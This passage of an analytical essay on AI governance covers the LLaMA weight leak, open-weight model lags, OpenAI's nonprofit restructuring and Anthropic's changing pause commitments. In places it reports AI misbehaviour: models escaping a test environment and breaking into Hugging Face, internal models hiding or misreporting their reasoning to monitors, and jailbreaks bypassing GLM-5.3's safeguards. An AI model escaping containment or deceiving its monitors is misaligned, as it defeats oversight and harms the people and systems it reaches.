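If the danger turns out to be small, a rehearsal may lead people to take the next warning less seriously. Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, came to have some doubts himself. In a passage that Willison (2024) reproduces, he warned against using "imagined future risks" to justify present policies when nobody can reliably predict what will happen or how severe it will be. He still stood by OpenAI's original advice that governments should monitor the technology more systematically.

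It is hard to judge from 2019 alone whether OpenAI withheld GPT-2 out of self-interest. It had no product to protect, and it published the whole model within the year. But it kept the weights of its next large language models private and sold access to them, and it did not release the weights of another until gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. By then, keeping weights private suited both its safety policy and its business, so one could no longer infer much about its motives from the practice.

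### LLaMA's leaked weights

On 24 February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four models with between 7 and 65 billion parameters. Meta wanted to let researchers without huge computing budgets study such models, while also preventing misuse. Researchers at universities, government bodies, civil society groups and industrial laboratories could apply for the weights, and Meta granted access case by case under a noncommercial licence.

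On 3 March somebody posted a torrent link to the weights on 4chan, a message board. People who download a torrent also share pieces of the file with others, so there was no central copy to remove. Meta sent takedown requests to sites that hosted or linked to the files, and kept approving researchers. Within about ten days of the leak, a programmer had the smallest model running on a laptop.

Meta had limited who received LLaMA's weights, but every recipient could copy them. To use invented numbers, if 1,000 people hold the weights and each has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking them in a given week, the chance of a leak that week is about 63%. OpenAI had shared the full GPT-2 with far fewer partners, under legal agreements. A developer can avoid the problem almost entirely by running the model on its own computers and letting researchers send it questions, but researchers then cannot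 examine the weights, and letting them do so was much of LLaMA's purpose.

Even a hosted model can leak if its developer is preparing to publish it. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) records that in 2022 Stability AI planned to offer its image generator, Stable Diffusion, as a hosted service before releasing the weights, but they leaked after 12 days.

A leak of weights is permanent because anyone with a copy can make more. If 10,000 people had copies and the company managed to delete 99.9% of them, the remaining ten could replace the rest in an afternoon. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the developer also permanently loses the controls that come with keeping the weights, including the option of withdrawing the model. This makes a leak of weights more serious than a leaked password,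 which its owner can change.

On 18 July 2023 Meta released a successor, Llama 2, whose weights anyone could download after accepting a licence. The licence allowed most commercial use but had some restrictions. For example, companies with more than 700 million monthly users had to ask for permission. Meta could have guarded Llama 2 more closely despite the leak, because it was a new model. Meta had also seen from the leak how much outside developers would build on its work for free, which gave it a commercial reason to be open. It later became less open. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, lists Meta's Muse Spark model of April 2026 as available only through Meta's own service.

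### How far behind downloadable models are

A restricted model's abilities can spread without a leak if another company publishes the weights of an equally capable model. Several groups now measure how long that takes.

The newest figures are from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 3 December 2026). For each downloadable model, Raschka found the first day on which a publicly available closed model had scored at least as high on an index of AI ability. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because it was still the best downloadable model and the gap grows by a day every day until somebody publishes a better one. The best American downloadable model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

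Epoch AI accounts for that growth by averaging the lag over every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day, it took the best downloadable model and looked for the most recent date on which the best closed model had not been significantly better. It recalculated its index many times from random resamples of the test results, and counted the downloadable model as having caught up if it won in at least 5% of these recalculations. The average lag was four months by this generous test, and six months when the downloadable model had to have the higher score outright. The generous test had given a lag of about three months for January 2023 to October 2025.

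Both methods probably understate the gap. Downloadable models tend to do worse on private tests, which their developers cannot prepare for. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of 8 to 10 months on private tests, compared with 4 to 6 months on public ones. Leading companies also keep some of their best models to themselves, so the lag is measured from too late a date.

The estimates are a little longer for hacking, the ability companies have most often restricted in 2026. AISI found in the summer that the best downloadable models were 4 to 7 months behind, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimated that the newer model GLM-5.3 was 6 to 7 months behind. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), written for Anthropic, judged that a downloadable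 model had reached comparable abilities about five months after the company announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it had withheld from general release.

These figures suggest that a company can usefully withhold a general capability for a few months, perhaps most of a year. Once an equally capable model is free to download, keeping the original private protects very little. The lag might be longer for a model that nobody outside the company can use, since rivals sometimes train on the outputs of released models, but none of these measurements tests that.

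The value of a few months' delay depends on what defenders need to do. They can find and repair many software flaws in that time, but they cannot replace old equipment in every hospital. Even a repaired flaw can remain dangerous until users install the update. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.3 built working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each, from Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users.

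The developer of the best downloadable model therefore has as much influence over the length of the delay as the company that restricted the original. In August 2026, Z.ai, the Chinese company behind GLM-5.3, postponed publishing the model's weights for two weeks because of its hacking ability, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai gave selected security partners early access, worked on the model's safeguards, and acknowledged that it would have no control over the model once the weights were public. When Fasano and colleagues tested the published model, simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but AISI had also met little resistance from the downloadable models it tested earlier that summer.

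## OpenAI's nonprofit control and profit cap

OpenAI could reverse its decision to withhold GPT-2 at any time. Its founders had also tried to set limits that would be harder to drop, by writing them into the organisation's legal structure. A nonprofit board would control the business, and investors' profits would be capped. The board used this control in November 2023 to dismiss the chief executive, but had to reinstate him within five days. OpenAI removed the profit cap in 2025, although the nonprofit still has legal control.

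### A charity, a charter and a cap

Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015. Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that they feared what might happen if one person or a profit-seeking company controlled advanced AI. OpenAI's mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits everyone. A nonprofit has no shareholders to sue directors who neglect its purpose, so in Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, the attorney general represents the beneficiaries. OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

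In its 2018 charter, OpenAI defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. It worried that the last stage of development would become a race with no time for precautions. If a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting this project". A typical trigger would be the project having a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

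In the racing model described earlier, this amounts to a promise of low enmity, because a team willing to help the leader has less reason to skimp on safety to overtake it. But OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival was careful enough and close enough to success, so it might never have to admit the condition had been met.

By 2017 the founders had concluded they needed a for-profit arm to raise money and attract researchers. Musk wanted control, the others disagreed, and he left the board in February 2018. In March 2019, a month after announcing GPT-2, OpenAI created a subsidiary, OpenAI LP. OpenAI (2019) explained it would need billions of dollars for computing and staff. Investors and employees could earn a limited return, and anything above the limit would go to the nonprofit. The limit for the first investors was 100 times what they put in.

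Investors also signed agreements accepting that the charter came first, even if they lost their whole stake. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could have a financial interest in the subsidiary, and those directors could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

TechCrunch illustrated the cap with an investment of $10 million, on which the investor could receive at most $1 billion.

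| Return before the cap | Investor keeps | Nonprofit receives |
|---|---|---|
| $600 million | $600 million | Nothing |
| $1 billion | $1 billion | Nothing |
| $5 billion | $1 billion | $4 billion |

OpenAI later justified the cap on safety grounds, saying that without one it might have an incentive to "capture value without bound" and release something catastrophically dangerous. Suppose a cautious plan is certain to return $1 billion on this investment, while a reckless plan has an even chance of returning $5 billion or nothing. Without a cap, the reckless plan pays the investor $2.5 billion on average, so an investor who cares only about money prefers it. With the cap, it pays only $500 million on average, and the same investor prefers the cautious plan.

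The cap has no such effect on smaller sums. If the cautious plan would return $100 million and the reckless one has an even chance of returning $1 billion or nothing, the investor prefers the reckless plan with or without the cap. Very few investments return a hundredfold, and TechCrunch reported concern that OpenAI might be no different from other AI start-ups.

OpenAI negotiated later caps with each investor, according to *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, which cites Altman's 2021 remark that the cap was in "single digits now". But *The Economist* reported in 2023 that a rule change would raise the original cap by 20% a year from 2025, enough to double it about every four years. OpenAI was therefore loosening the cap before it abolished it.

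### Five days in November 2023

Microsoft invested $13 billion in OpenAI between 2019 and 2023. When the partnership began, Brockman told Fortune (2019) that OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation" to license its technology, and would refuse if a licence went against the mission. OpenAI did have that right, but refusing Microsoft, its main supplier, would have been very expensive, because OpenAI trained its models on Microsoft's computers and needed far more money than donors had given it.

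On 17 November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Four of the six directors supported the decision; Altman and Brockman were the other two. The four had clear legal authority to dismiss him and did not need Microsoft's consent. Brockman resigned the same day.

Within three days Microsoft had offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, signed it too. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) recounts that Altman returned within days. Three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

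The board controlled the legal entity, including its contracts and model weights. But OpenAI depended on its staff to build the next model, and they were free to leave for a competitor because California does not enforce noncompete agreements. Microsoft could pay them and supply the computers, and it already had a licence to much of OpenAI's technology. Many employees also expected to sell shares soon in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion, and the crisis put that sale at risk.

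OpenAI's board, unlike the US Army with its atomic scientists in 1944, had little hold over the people it was trying to govern. If the board had refused to back down, much the same group would probably have continued the work at Microsoft, without a charter or a profit cap. *The New York Times* reported that Helen Toner, a director, told executives that destroying the company could be consistent with its mission. That might have been true if closing the company had ended the research, but most of the work would have continued elsewhere.

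The crisis was an imperfect test of whether a board could stop a dangerous model. The law firm WilmerHale, which investigated for OpenAI, concluded in 2024 that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust, not concern about product safety. The directors also explained very little in public, which made it hard for anyone to take their side. Employees might have behaved differently if the board had shown them evidence of serious danger. Still, the board could not enforce an unpopular decision against staff who could work elsewhere.

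### The deal of October 2025

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control. According to Not For Private Gain, a coalition critical of the restructuring, the plan was for two separate organisations. The business would become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a duty to pursue a stated public purpose as well as its shareholders' interests. The nonprofit would do charitable work with no explicit connection to AI safety.

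The attorneys general of Delaware and California, Kathy Jennings and Rob Bonta, were already examining OpenAI's plans. Under pressure from both, OpenAI agreed in 2025 to keep the nonprofit in control. It also had a financial reason to settle the matter quickly, because SoftBank, a large Japanese investor, could reduce its planned investment if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year. OpenAI completed the change on 28 October. OpenAI's *Our structure* sets out the new ownership, which differs from the old arrangement in these ways:

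| | From 2019 | Since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Investors' returns | Capped, at 100 times for the first round | Unlimited |
| Nonprofit's financial interest | Everything above the caps | 26% of the shares at completion, and a right to more if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years |
| Nonprofit's control | Its board governed the subsidiary | It appoints the company's directors and can replace them |

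The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received shares worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27% of the company, and employees and other investors held the rest. OpenAI also agreed to buy another $250 billion of computing from Microsoft, according to Fortune (2025).

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) contains the conditions in most detail. The foundation controls the company through a special class of shares, called Class N. As Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, points out, it could sell its entire 26% stake and still control the board. Other conditions concern safety and oversight:

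- On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission and ignore shareholders' financial interests.
- The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release, even one that OpenAI's own safety framework would permit.
- The committee's chair cannot sit on the company's board, and within a year at least one more foundation director had to serve only on the foundation's board.
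- The foundation must give California 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control, a new mission or weaker Class N rights.
- The company must publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year.

OpenAI cannot end the California agreement without the state's consent, and a San Francisco court would settle any dispute. This makes the promises harder to abandon than a policy that managers can rewrite. But the foundation's board can still give up its Class N shares. The notice period gives California time to object, and possibly to sue, but no automatic veto.

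The conditions also do little to prevent a repeat of the board's defeat in 2023. The board already had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but employees could leave and investors could hire them elsewhere, as they still can.

### More money for the mission, or less restraint?

Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, argues in *Built to benefit everyone* (2025) that the change gives the nonprofit major resources for its mission before AGI arrives, and that its stake will grow as the company succeeds. Under the old arrangement, the nonprofit might have waited many years for investors to reach their caps. Taylor also announced an initial commitment of $25 billion for health research and for protecting society against AI's risks.

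Critics answer that the nonprofit gave up something far more valuable. *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, argues that it had held most of the profit interests in a company worth well over $500 billion. Mowshowitz compares the settlement to a mugging in which the victim persuades the mugger to take half the money instead of all of it.

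Whether the nonprofit would receive more under the profit caps or from its 26% of the shares depends on how much the company eventually earns. Suppose the caps together allowed investors and employees $500 billion (an invented figure). If the company pays out V in total, the nonprofit would have received V − $500 billion under the caps, or nothing if V was smaller than that. With its shares, it receives 0.26V. The caps would have given it more only if V exceeded about $676 billion.

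The new terms are better for the nonprofit if OpenAI does moderately well, and probably much worse if it makes the extreme profits the cap was meant for. If the company pays out $400 billion, the nonprofit gets $104 billion instead of nothing. If it pays out $10 trillion, the nonprofit gets $2.6 trillion instead of $9.5 trillion, although its right to extra shares would narrow that gap.

The critics have the better argument about restraint. Investors now profit from every additional dollar, so the reckless plan in the earlier example is attractive again. The foundation may do a lot of good with its money, but its grants don't change that incentive.

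### Is the nonprofit still in control?

Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Some evidence emerged in May 2026, when Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee, testified that the committee had twice formally requested delays to models and met no pushback. He said its requests for information had also delayed other releases. The committee therefore has some effect, but outsiders do not know which models it delayed or for how long, so they cannot tell whether it could stop an important product.

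That July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Not For Private Gain (2026) reports that OpenAI's responders had linked suspicious activity to the test on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required". The power to halt a release did not help, because the models did the damage during internal testing.

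The committee also has authority over safety during development, but it can act on it only if someone tells it what is happening. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether anyone told it. Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the committee's part-time members had any dedicated staff. In November, California sued OpenAI over the incident, the *Los Angeles Times* reported.

In September, about six weeks before the one-year deadline, the foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, as the second director who serves only on its own board. But the *OpenAI Report Card*, another critical assessment, notes that the other nine of the foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. These nine must supervise, on the public's behalf, decisions they helped make for the company.

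It is unclear whether the charter's promise to assist a safer rival still holds. Euronews (2026) reported in April that OpenAI's new statement of principles left it out. The original charter remains on OpenAI's website, as the California agreement requires, but OpenAI has not explained how it would carry out the promise. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, found that OpenAI had also dropped the word "safely" from its mission statement. That change matters less than it might seem, because the attorneys general bound the company to the mission in the nonprofit's legal charter and added separate safety duties.

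Musk's lawsuit could have undone much of the restructuring. He had given the nonprofit $38 million, and in 2024 he sued, accusing Altman and Brockman of betraying its charitable purpose. He wanted the court to remove both men, dismantle the for-profit business and return up to $150 billion to the nonprofit. OpenAI replied that Musk had supported a for-profit arm himself, had attached no conditions to his gifts, and was trying to hurt a competitor of his own AI company, xAI.

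On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial, an advisory jury took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for suing (Fortune, 2026). The judge agreed and dismissed the case, so the court never decided whether OpenAI had broken a binding promise. Musk's lawyer said he would appeal. The result shows a weakness in relying on donors to enforce a nonprofit's purpose. When an organisation changes gradually, a donor may have little harm to point to at first, and may miss the deadline by waiting for clear proof.

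OpenAI filed preliminary paperwork for a stock-market listing in June 2026 (Scripps News, *OpenAI files paperwork opening the door to becoming a publicly traded company*, 2026). Not For Private Gain wants OpenAI to confirm that the foundation's Class N powers and the safety committee's contractual rights would survive a listing. Even if those powers and rights survive, directors who halted a major release would probably face more pressure than before the listing, because shareholders could see the loss in the share price the same day.

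## AI companies' promises to pause

OpenAI had to negotiate with two attorneys general to change its legal structure. Anthropic's best-known limit was easier to change, because it was in a company policy that the board could rewrite. In September 2023 Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, which included a promise to stop work on a model if it became dangerous before the right protections were ready. Anthropic dropped that promise in February 2026. Nine months later it slowed down, although its policy did not clearly require it to.

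### The promise of 2023

The original policy matched levels of AI capability with sets of protections called AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. For example, a model that could help people with modest resources make chemical or biological weapons would need ASL-3. This meant filters to block dangerous requests and answers, and better security against theft of the model's weights. If a model reached the next capability level before its protections were in place, Anthropic would pause its development and release. Anthropic called this a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safety measures, as Williams and Freund recount in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research organisation GovAI.

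Anthropic hoped the policy would push its own staff to finish safeguards on time and encourage other companies to copy it. Anthropic (2026) says both happened to some extent. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months, and Anthropic switched on ASL-3 protections in May 2025. But that same month it made ASL-3 easier to meet by no longer requiring security against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic (2026) describes this as a minor revision in its version history. A company that can change a standard just as it has to meet it is less likely to have to pause.

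The policy also had an exception for emergencies, in a footnote. The example in the 2023 version was a situation where a "clearly bad actor" was developing AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, and AI would help with defence. In October 2024, Anthropic broadened the exception to cover ordinary competition with a less careful company, though Anthropic would also urge the US government to act.

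Williams and Freund point out that the exception made all the policy's commitments conditional in principle. But Anthropic had given the impression that the promise to pause was binding and had not corrected that impression, so some people lost trust in the company when it dropped the promise.

### What changed in version 3.0

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February. It separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do from what the company thinks every frontier developer should do.

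| What AI can do | Anthropic's own plan | Its advice to the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training make known types of chemical or biological weapons | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | Make a strong case that neither users nor thieves of the weights become much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Help expert teams make new weapons far deadlier than COVID-19 | Extend those protections to more uses; advise policymakers on detection and response | Make the same case against well-resourced attackers |
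| Secretly sabotage important work, such as the training of later models | Report on the models' abilities and behaviour, and on how staff monitor them | Make a strong case that the models will not do this |
| Automate or dramatically speed up the work of large research teams | Do ambitious security research, log all critical AI development, test models for bad behaviour, publish reports with outside review | Make a strong case that even states and malicious employees could not misuse the models, and that the models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe themselves |

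The middle column comes closest to a binding commitment, although the board can still change it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold Anthropic to its mission. Anthropic says it will promote the measures in the right-hand column but "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". These include security at roughly level 4 on a RAND Corporation scale, which would protect model weights from theft by governments. In the earlier policy, Anthropic had presented that level of security as its own commitment.

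Anthropic also removed the language that implied it would pause, and stopped specifying protections several levels ahead. It dropped nuclear and radiological risks from the policy, along with references to hacking, which had been under assessment without being a formal category. But hacking soon became the main reason for withholding models such as Claude Mythos Preview.

Anthropic replaced the old promise with two kinds of public document. One, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, sets goals that Anthropic will grade itself on but does not have to meet. By April it had met two of them by launching some ambitious security research projects and finishing an internal report on data retention. These steps were useful but fairly easy, since launching a project is much easier than completing it.

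Every three to six months, Anthropic must also publish a Risk Report on its public models and on any internal ones that pose significant extra risk. In it, Anthropic must say when a model is dangerous in absolute terms, even if it thinks the model adds little to the danger from other companies' models. If this argument is a major part of the decision to go ahead, the board and the trust must approve the report. Outside review is required only when a report leaves out important information and covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that could roughly double the pace of AI progress seen between 2018 and 2024.

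An appendix still promises delay in two situations, both involving highly capable models:

- Anthropic has, or will soon have, such a model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case. It will then delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

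Neither covers a close race in which one competitor is careless, the situation Anthropic says it wants to prepare for. In the stag hunt described earlier, Anthropic is promising to hold back only when it is nearly certain that everyone else will. That might be a sensible strategy for a company that fears being left behind. But the promise requires such strong evidence that it may never apply, and the appendix says Anthropic will often lack the information to tell whether it does.

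In April 2026, version 3.1 clarified that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate. Any company has that freedom. The 2023 promise was valuable because it described circumstances in which Anthropic would have to pause.

### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic mainly argued that if one developer paused and the others did not, the least careful would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Williams and Freund agree that this problem is real, and most of the race models described earlier support this view. But in Gan's model, even a lab that slows down alone makes everyone somewhat safer. So a pause by one company may achieve much less than a joint pause but still not make matters worse. Anthropic also acknowledged that the situation it feared had not yet arisen.

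Williams and Freund argue that if competition is the problem, Anthropic should have campaigned harder for regulation. They also list modest promises it could have made on its own, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals, or board approval before releasing models above a certain capability. Neither promise would have given a rival much of an advantage.

Anthropic also found the thresholds harder to apply than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. A large laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish. This uncertainty explains why Anthropic struggled to persuade governments and other companies, but it is a weaker reason for dropping the promise to pause,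 because Anthropic had dealt with the same uncertainty in 2025 by adding the safeguards as a precaution.

A related but more convincing argument is that if crossing a threshold means a pause that hurts its business, a company has a reason not to admit that it has crossed one. Removing the penalty makes an honest report more likely, but the report then has fewer consequences.

Anthropic had also hoped that evidence of dangerous capabilities would lead governments to make rules for all developers, but US federal policy moved towards competitiveness and growth. California, New York and the European Union did start requiring developers to publish safety frameworks, but making companies describe their precautions does little to help a company that wants its rivals to pause too.

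Finally, Anthropic argued that one company could not achieve some protections alone. It cited a RAND report which said that level 5 security, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community. But Anthropic now recommends roughly level 4 security for its highest threshold, and the report does not show that this was impossible. More importantly, a promise to stop if protections are not ready is meant for cases where they prove too difficult.

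Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about the new policy but came to see it more favourably. In their view, Anthropic could have kept the promise and fallen behind, kept it and used the exception, or dropped it openly. They prefer the last, because using the exception would have tempted Anthropic to play down the risk it was adding. They had also doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. Still, they worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the new reports, and they expect a report that admits unacceptable risk to attract much less attention than a pause would.

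Their preference for honesty is reasonable, but Anthropic loosened its policy when it could no longer rule out the danger, and gave competition, politics and difficulty as its reasons. Biologists, by contrast, relaxed the rules on recombinant DNA mainly because they learned that the danger was smaller than feared. Anthropic's change is close to the problem with conditional promises described earlier.

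### Other companies' clauses, and who checks

OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already made some of their protections depend on what rivals do. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 lets it lower its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must confirm that the risk has really changed, announce the adjustment, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and stay more protective than the rival. Under Google DeepMind's looser framework of February 2025, the company's adoption of the protocols may depend on whether other organisations adopt similar ones.

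OpenAI's clause is the easiest of the three to check, because it requires a rival's release and a public announcement. OpenAI also starts from a high level of protection and allows itself to reduce it, while Anthropic now starts from a lower level and promises to add more if its rivals do or if it has a clear lead.

In 2025 Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on whether they had kept their voluntary commitments to the White House, using what the companies disclosed. The average score was a little over half the available points, but it was only 17% on protecting model weights, where 11 companies scored zero. A company may protect its weights well and say little about how, so these low scores are better evidence of limited disclosure than of broken promises.

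Whether a company has published a framework is easier to verify. Sixteen companies agreed to publish one at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve companies that have done so.

Anthropic reviewed its own first year under the policy and reported several lapses in October 2024. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests left out standard techniques for bringing out a model's full abilities. In one area, it had not designed its tests to provide the safety margin the policy called for. Anthropic judged that none of this created more than minimal risk, which is plausible for models of that time. It then extended the permitted interval between tests from three months to six. Version 3.0 of the policy requires an outside review about once a year, which covers whether Anthropic followed the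 main procedures but not whether its decisions were safe.

### The slowdown of autumn 2026

Anthropic's leaders began calling for a slowdown about seven months after the company dropped its promise. In an essay published on 12 September 2026, Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since around the summer, and that companies had to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. He called this "pacing the frontier", a phrase that AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines as moderating when AI above a given level of capability gets built, in one country or worldwide.

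Amodei proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies with access similar to an employee's, joint control of the pace by industry and democratic governments, and coordination with China on safety while keeping export controls. Anthropic committed to the first. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from the company's October share-offering documents that it would not limit the pace of frontier AI development on its own. By his reading, Anthropic's business plan relied on using AI to build better AI, and the company told investors that it would otherwise lose to its rivals.

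Anthropic was speeding up. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied Anthropic's internal data from mid-August to late October and interviewed employees. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports METR's estimate that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR thought help from AI explained much of the increase.

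Outsiders cannot fully check that estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers go faster. Anthropic may be right, but keeping such evidence secret also makes it harder to verify that any developer is slowing down.

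On 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had met its policy's threshold for AI speeding up AI research. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models. It did not think its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had met the threshold, but it called that assessment uncertain.

Anthropic's 2023 approach would have required a pause if a model crossed a threshold before its protections were ready. Version 3.0 mainly required more safety work and reporting in that case. Amodei later explained that Anthropic had wanted better security and alignment (making a model reliably act as intended) for its next models than it had at the time. The old promise might therefore have required a pause that autumn, although nobody outside the company can be certain.

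Some employees wanted to go much further. On 24 November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report based on more than two dozen sources, described a debate inside both companies about whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Some people wanted to stop training new models altogether. Sources said the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or gave a false account of it to satisfy the people monitoring them. Several employees feared executives would put profit before safety.

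The sources were anonymous, and worried employees are more likely to talk to a reporter than contented ones. But the companies' public statements supported part of the account. OpenAI told Axios that it had new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Its chief scientist had proposed industry-wide limits on AI development, a proposal Altman called the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while. A company that proposes that everyone slow down gives up little unless the others agree. Anthropic told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and said it had delayed a model's training in order to improve security.

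Amodei gave the details in a second essay on 30 November. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, describes the main measures:

| Activity | Limit | What would end it |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining the next generation of models | Delay of at least six weeks, from November to January | Anthropic being satisfied with its progress on security and alignment |
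| General release of new frontier models | Paused; some launches have slipped | Better filters against misuse |
| Using a new frontier model for research on improving later models | Wait of 14 days after training | Nothing set; it is an experiment, and the wait may grow longer |

Pretraining is the first main stage of building a model, when it learns from a very large amount of data. Amodei said that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 others, including some of its most senior leaders in model development.

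If sincerity is judged by what a company gives up, the staff moves and the pause on releases are the best evidence of it, because they use up scarce skills and postpone sales. Investors did not seem worried. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). Investors may have thought the delay would cost little, or they may have valued a company that took more care, but we cannot tell which from one morning's trading.

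Amodei also asked Congress to make every frontier developer slow down. His proposed law would let the government block dangerous training, internal use or releases. It would also require companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve its successors. Anthropic's own 14-day wait is a small trial of this rule, meant as a first step towards preventing full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors without human involvement.

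Rivals had not obviously slowed. The day before Amodei's essay appeared, Google DeepMind said that using AI to help improve AI accounted for some of its Gemini models' recent progress.

### Six weeks or three days?

Amodei considers the six-week delay very substantial because the leading US companies are so close together. He adds that their models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If Anthropic led its nearest rival by three months, for example, a six-week delay would use up about half of that lead.

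The AI Futures Project reached a much smaller figure. Using a computer model of AI progress, it estimated that the six-week delay would put off dangerous AI capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about 5 to 7% of the delay (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). The estimate assumes that Anthropic postpones the pretraining run but continues its other research. Improvements found during those weeks could then go into the January run and recover much of the lost time. Lifland thinks the model slightly understates the delay's effect.

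Amodei's figure is how much of its lead Anthropic might give up, while the AI Futures Project estimates how much time the world gains. A delay can use up much of the company's lead and still do little to postpone the danger. The second figure is more useful for judging whether a delay makes anyone safer, though it depends heavily on uncertain assumptions about how AI speeds up research. It also leaves out that a delay may reduce risk if Anthropic uses the time to make its weights harder to steal.

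By the same modelling, the 14-day wait would matter more if Anthropic kept to it throughout the period when AI takes over AI research. Because the wait applies to each new frontier model, the delays would add up. It would postpone the full automation of that research by a median of about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. A wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the same milestones by about two months and 3.5 to 5 months respectively. That projection generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. The actual delay would depend heavily on which models Anthropic decides "advance the frontier".

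Critics who think superintelligent AI is coming soon consider all these delays far too short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares AI companies to someone driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and compares Amodei's offer to slowing down to 85. He assumes that six more generations of Claude might be enough to reach extremely powerful AI, in which case six waits of 14 days would total 84 days. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the US lead over China, and that the United States should therefore pause AI research and try to negotiate an international slowdown. Amodei still considers a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first.

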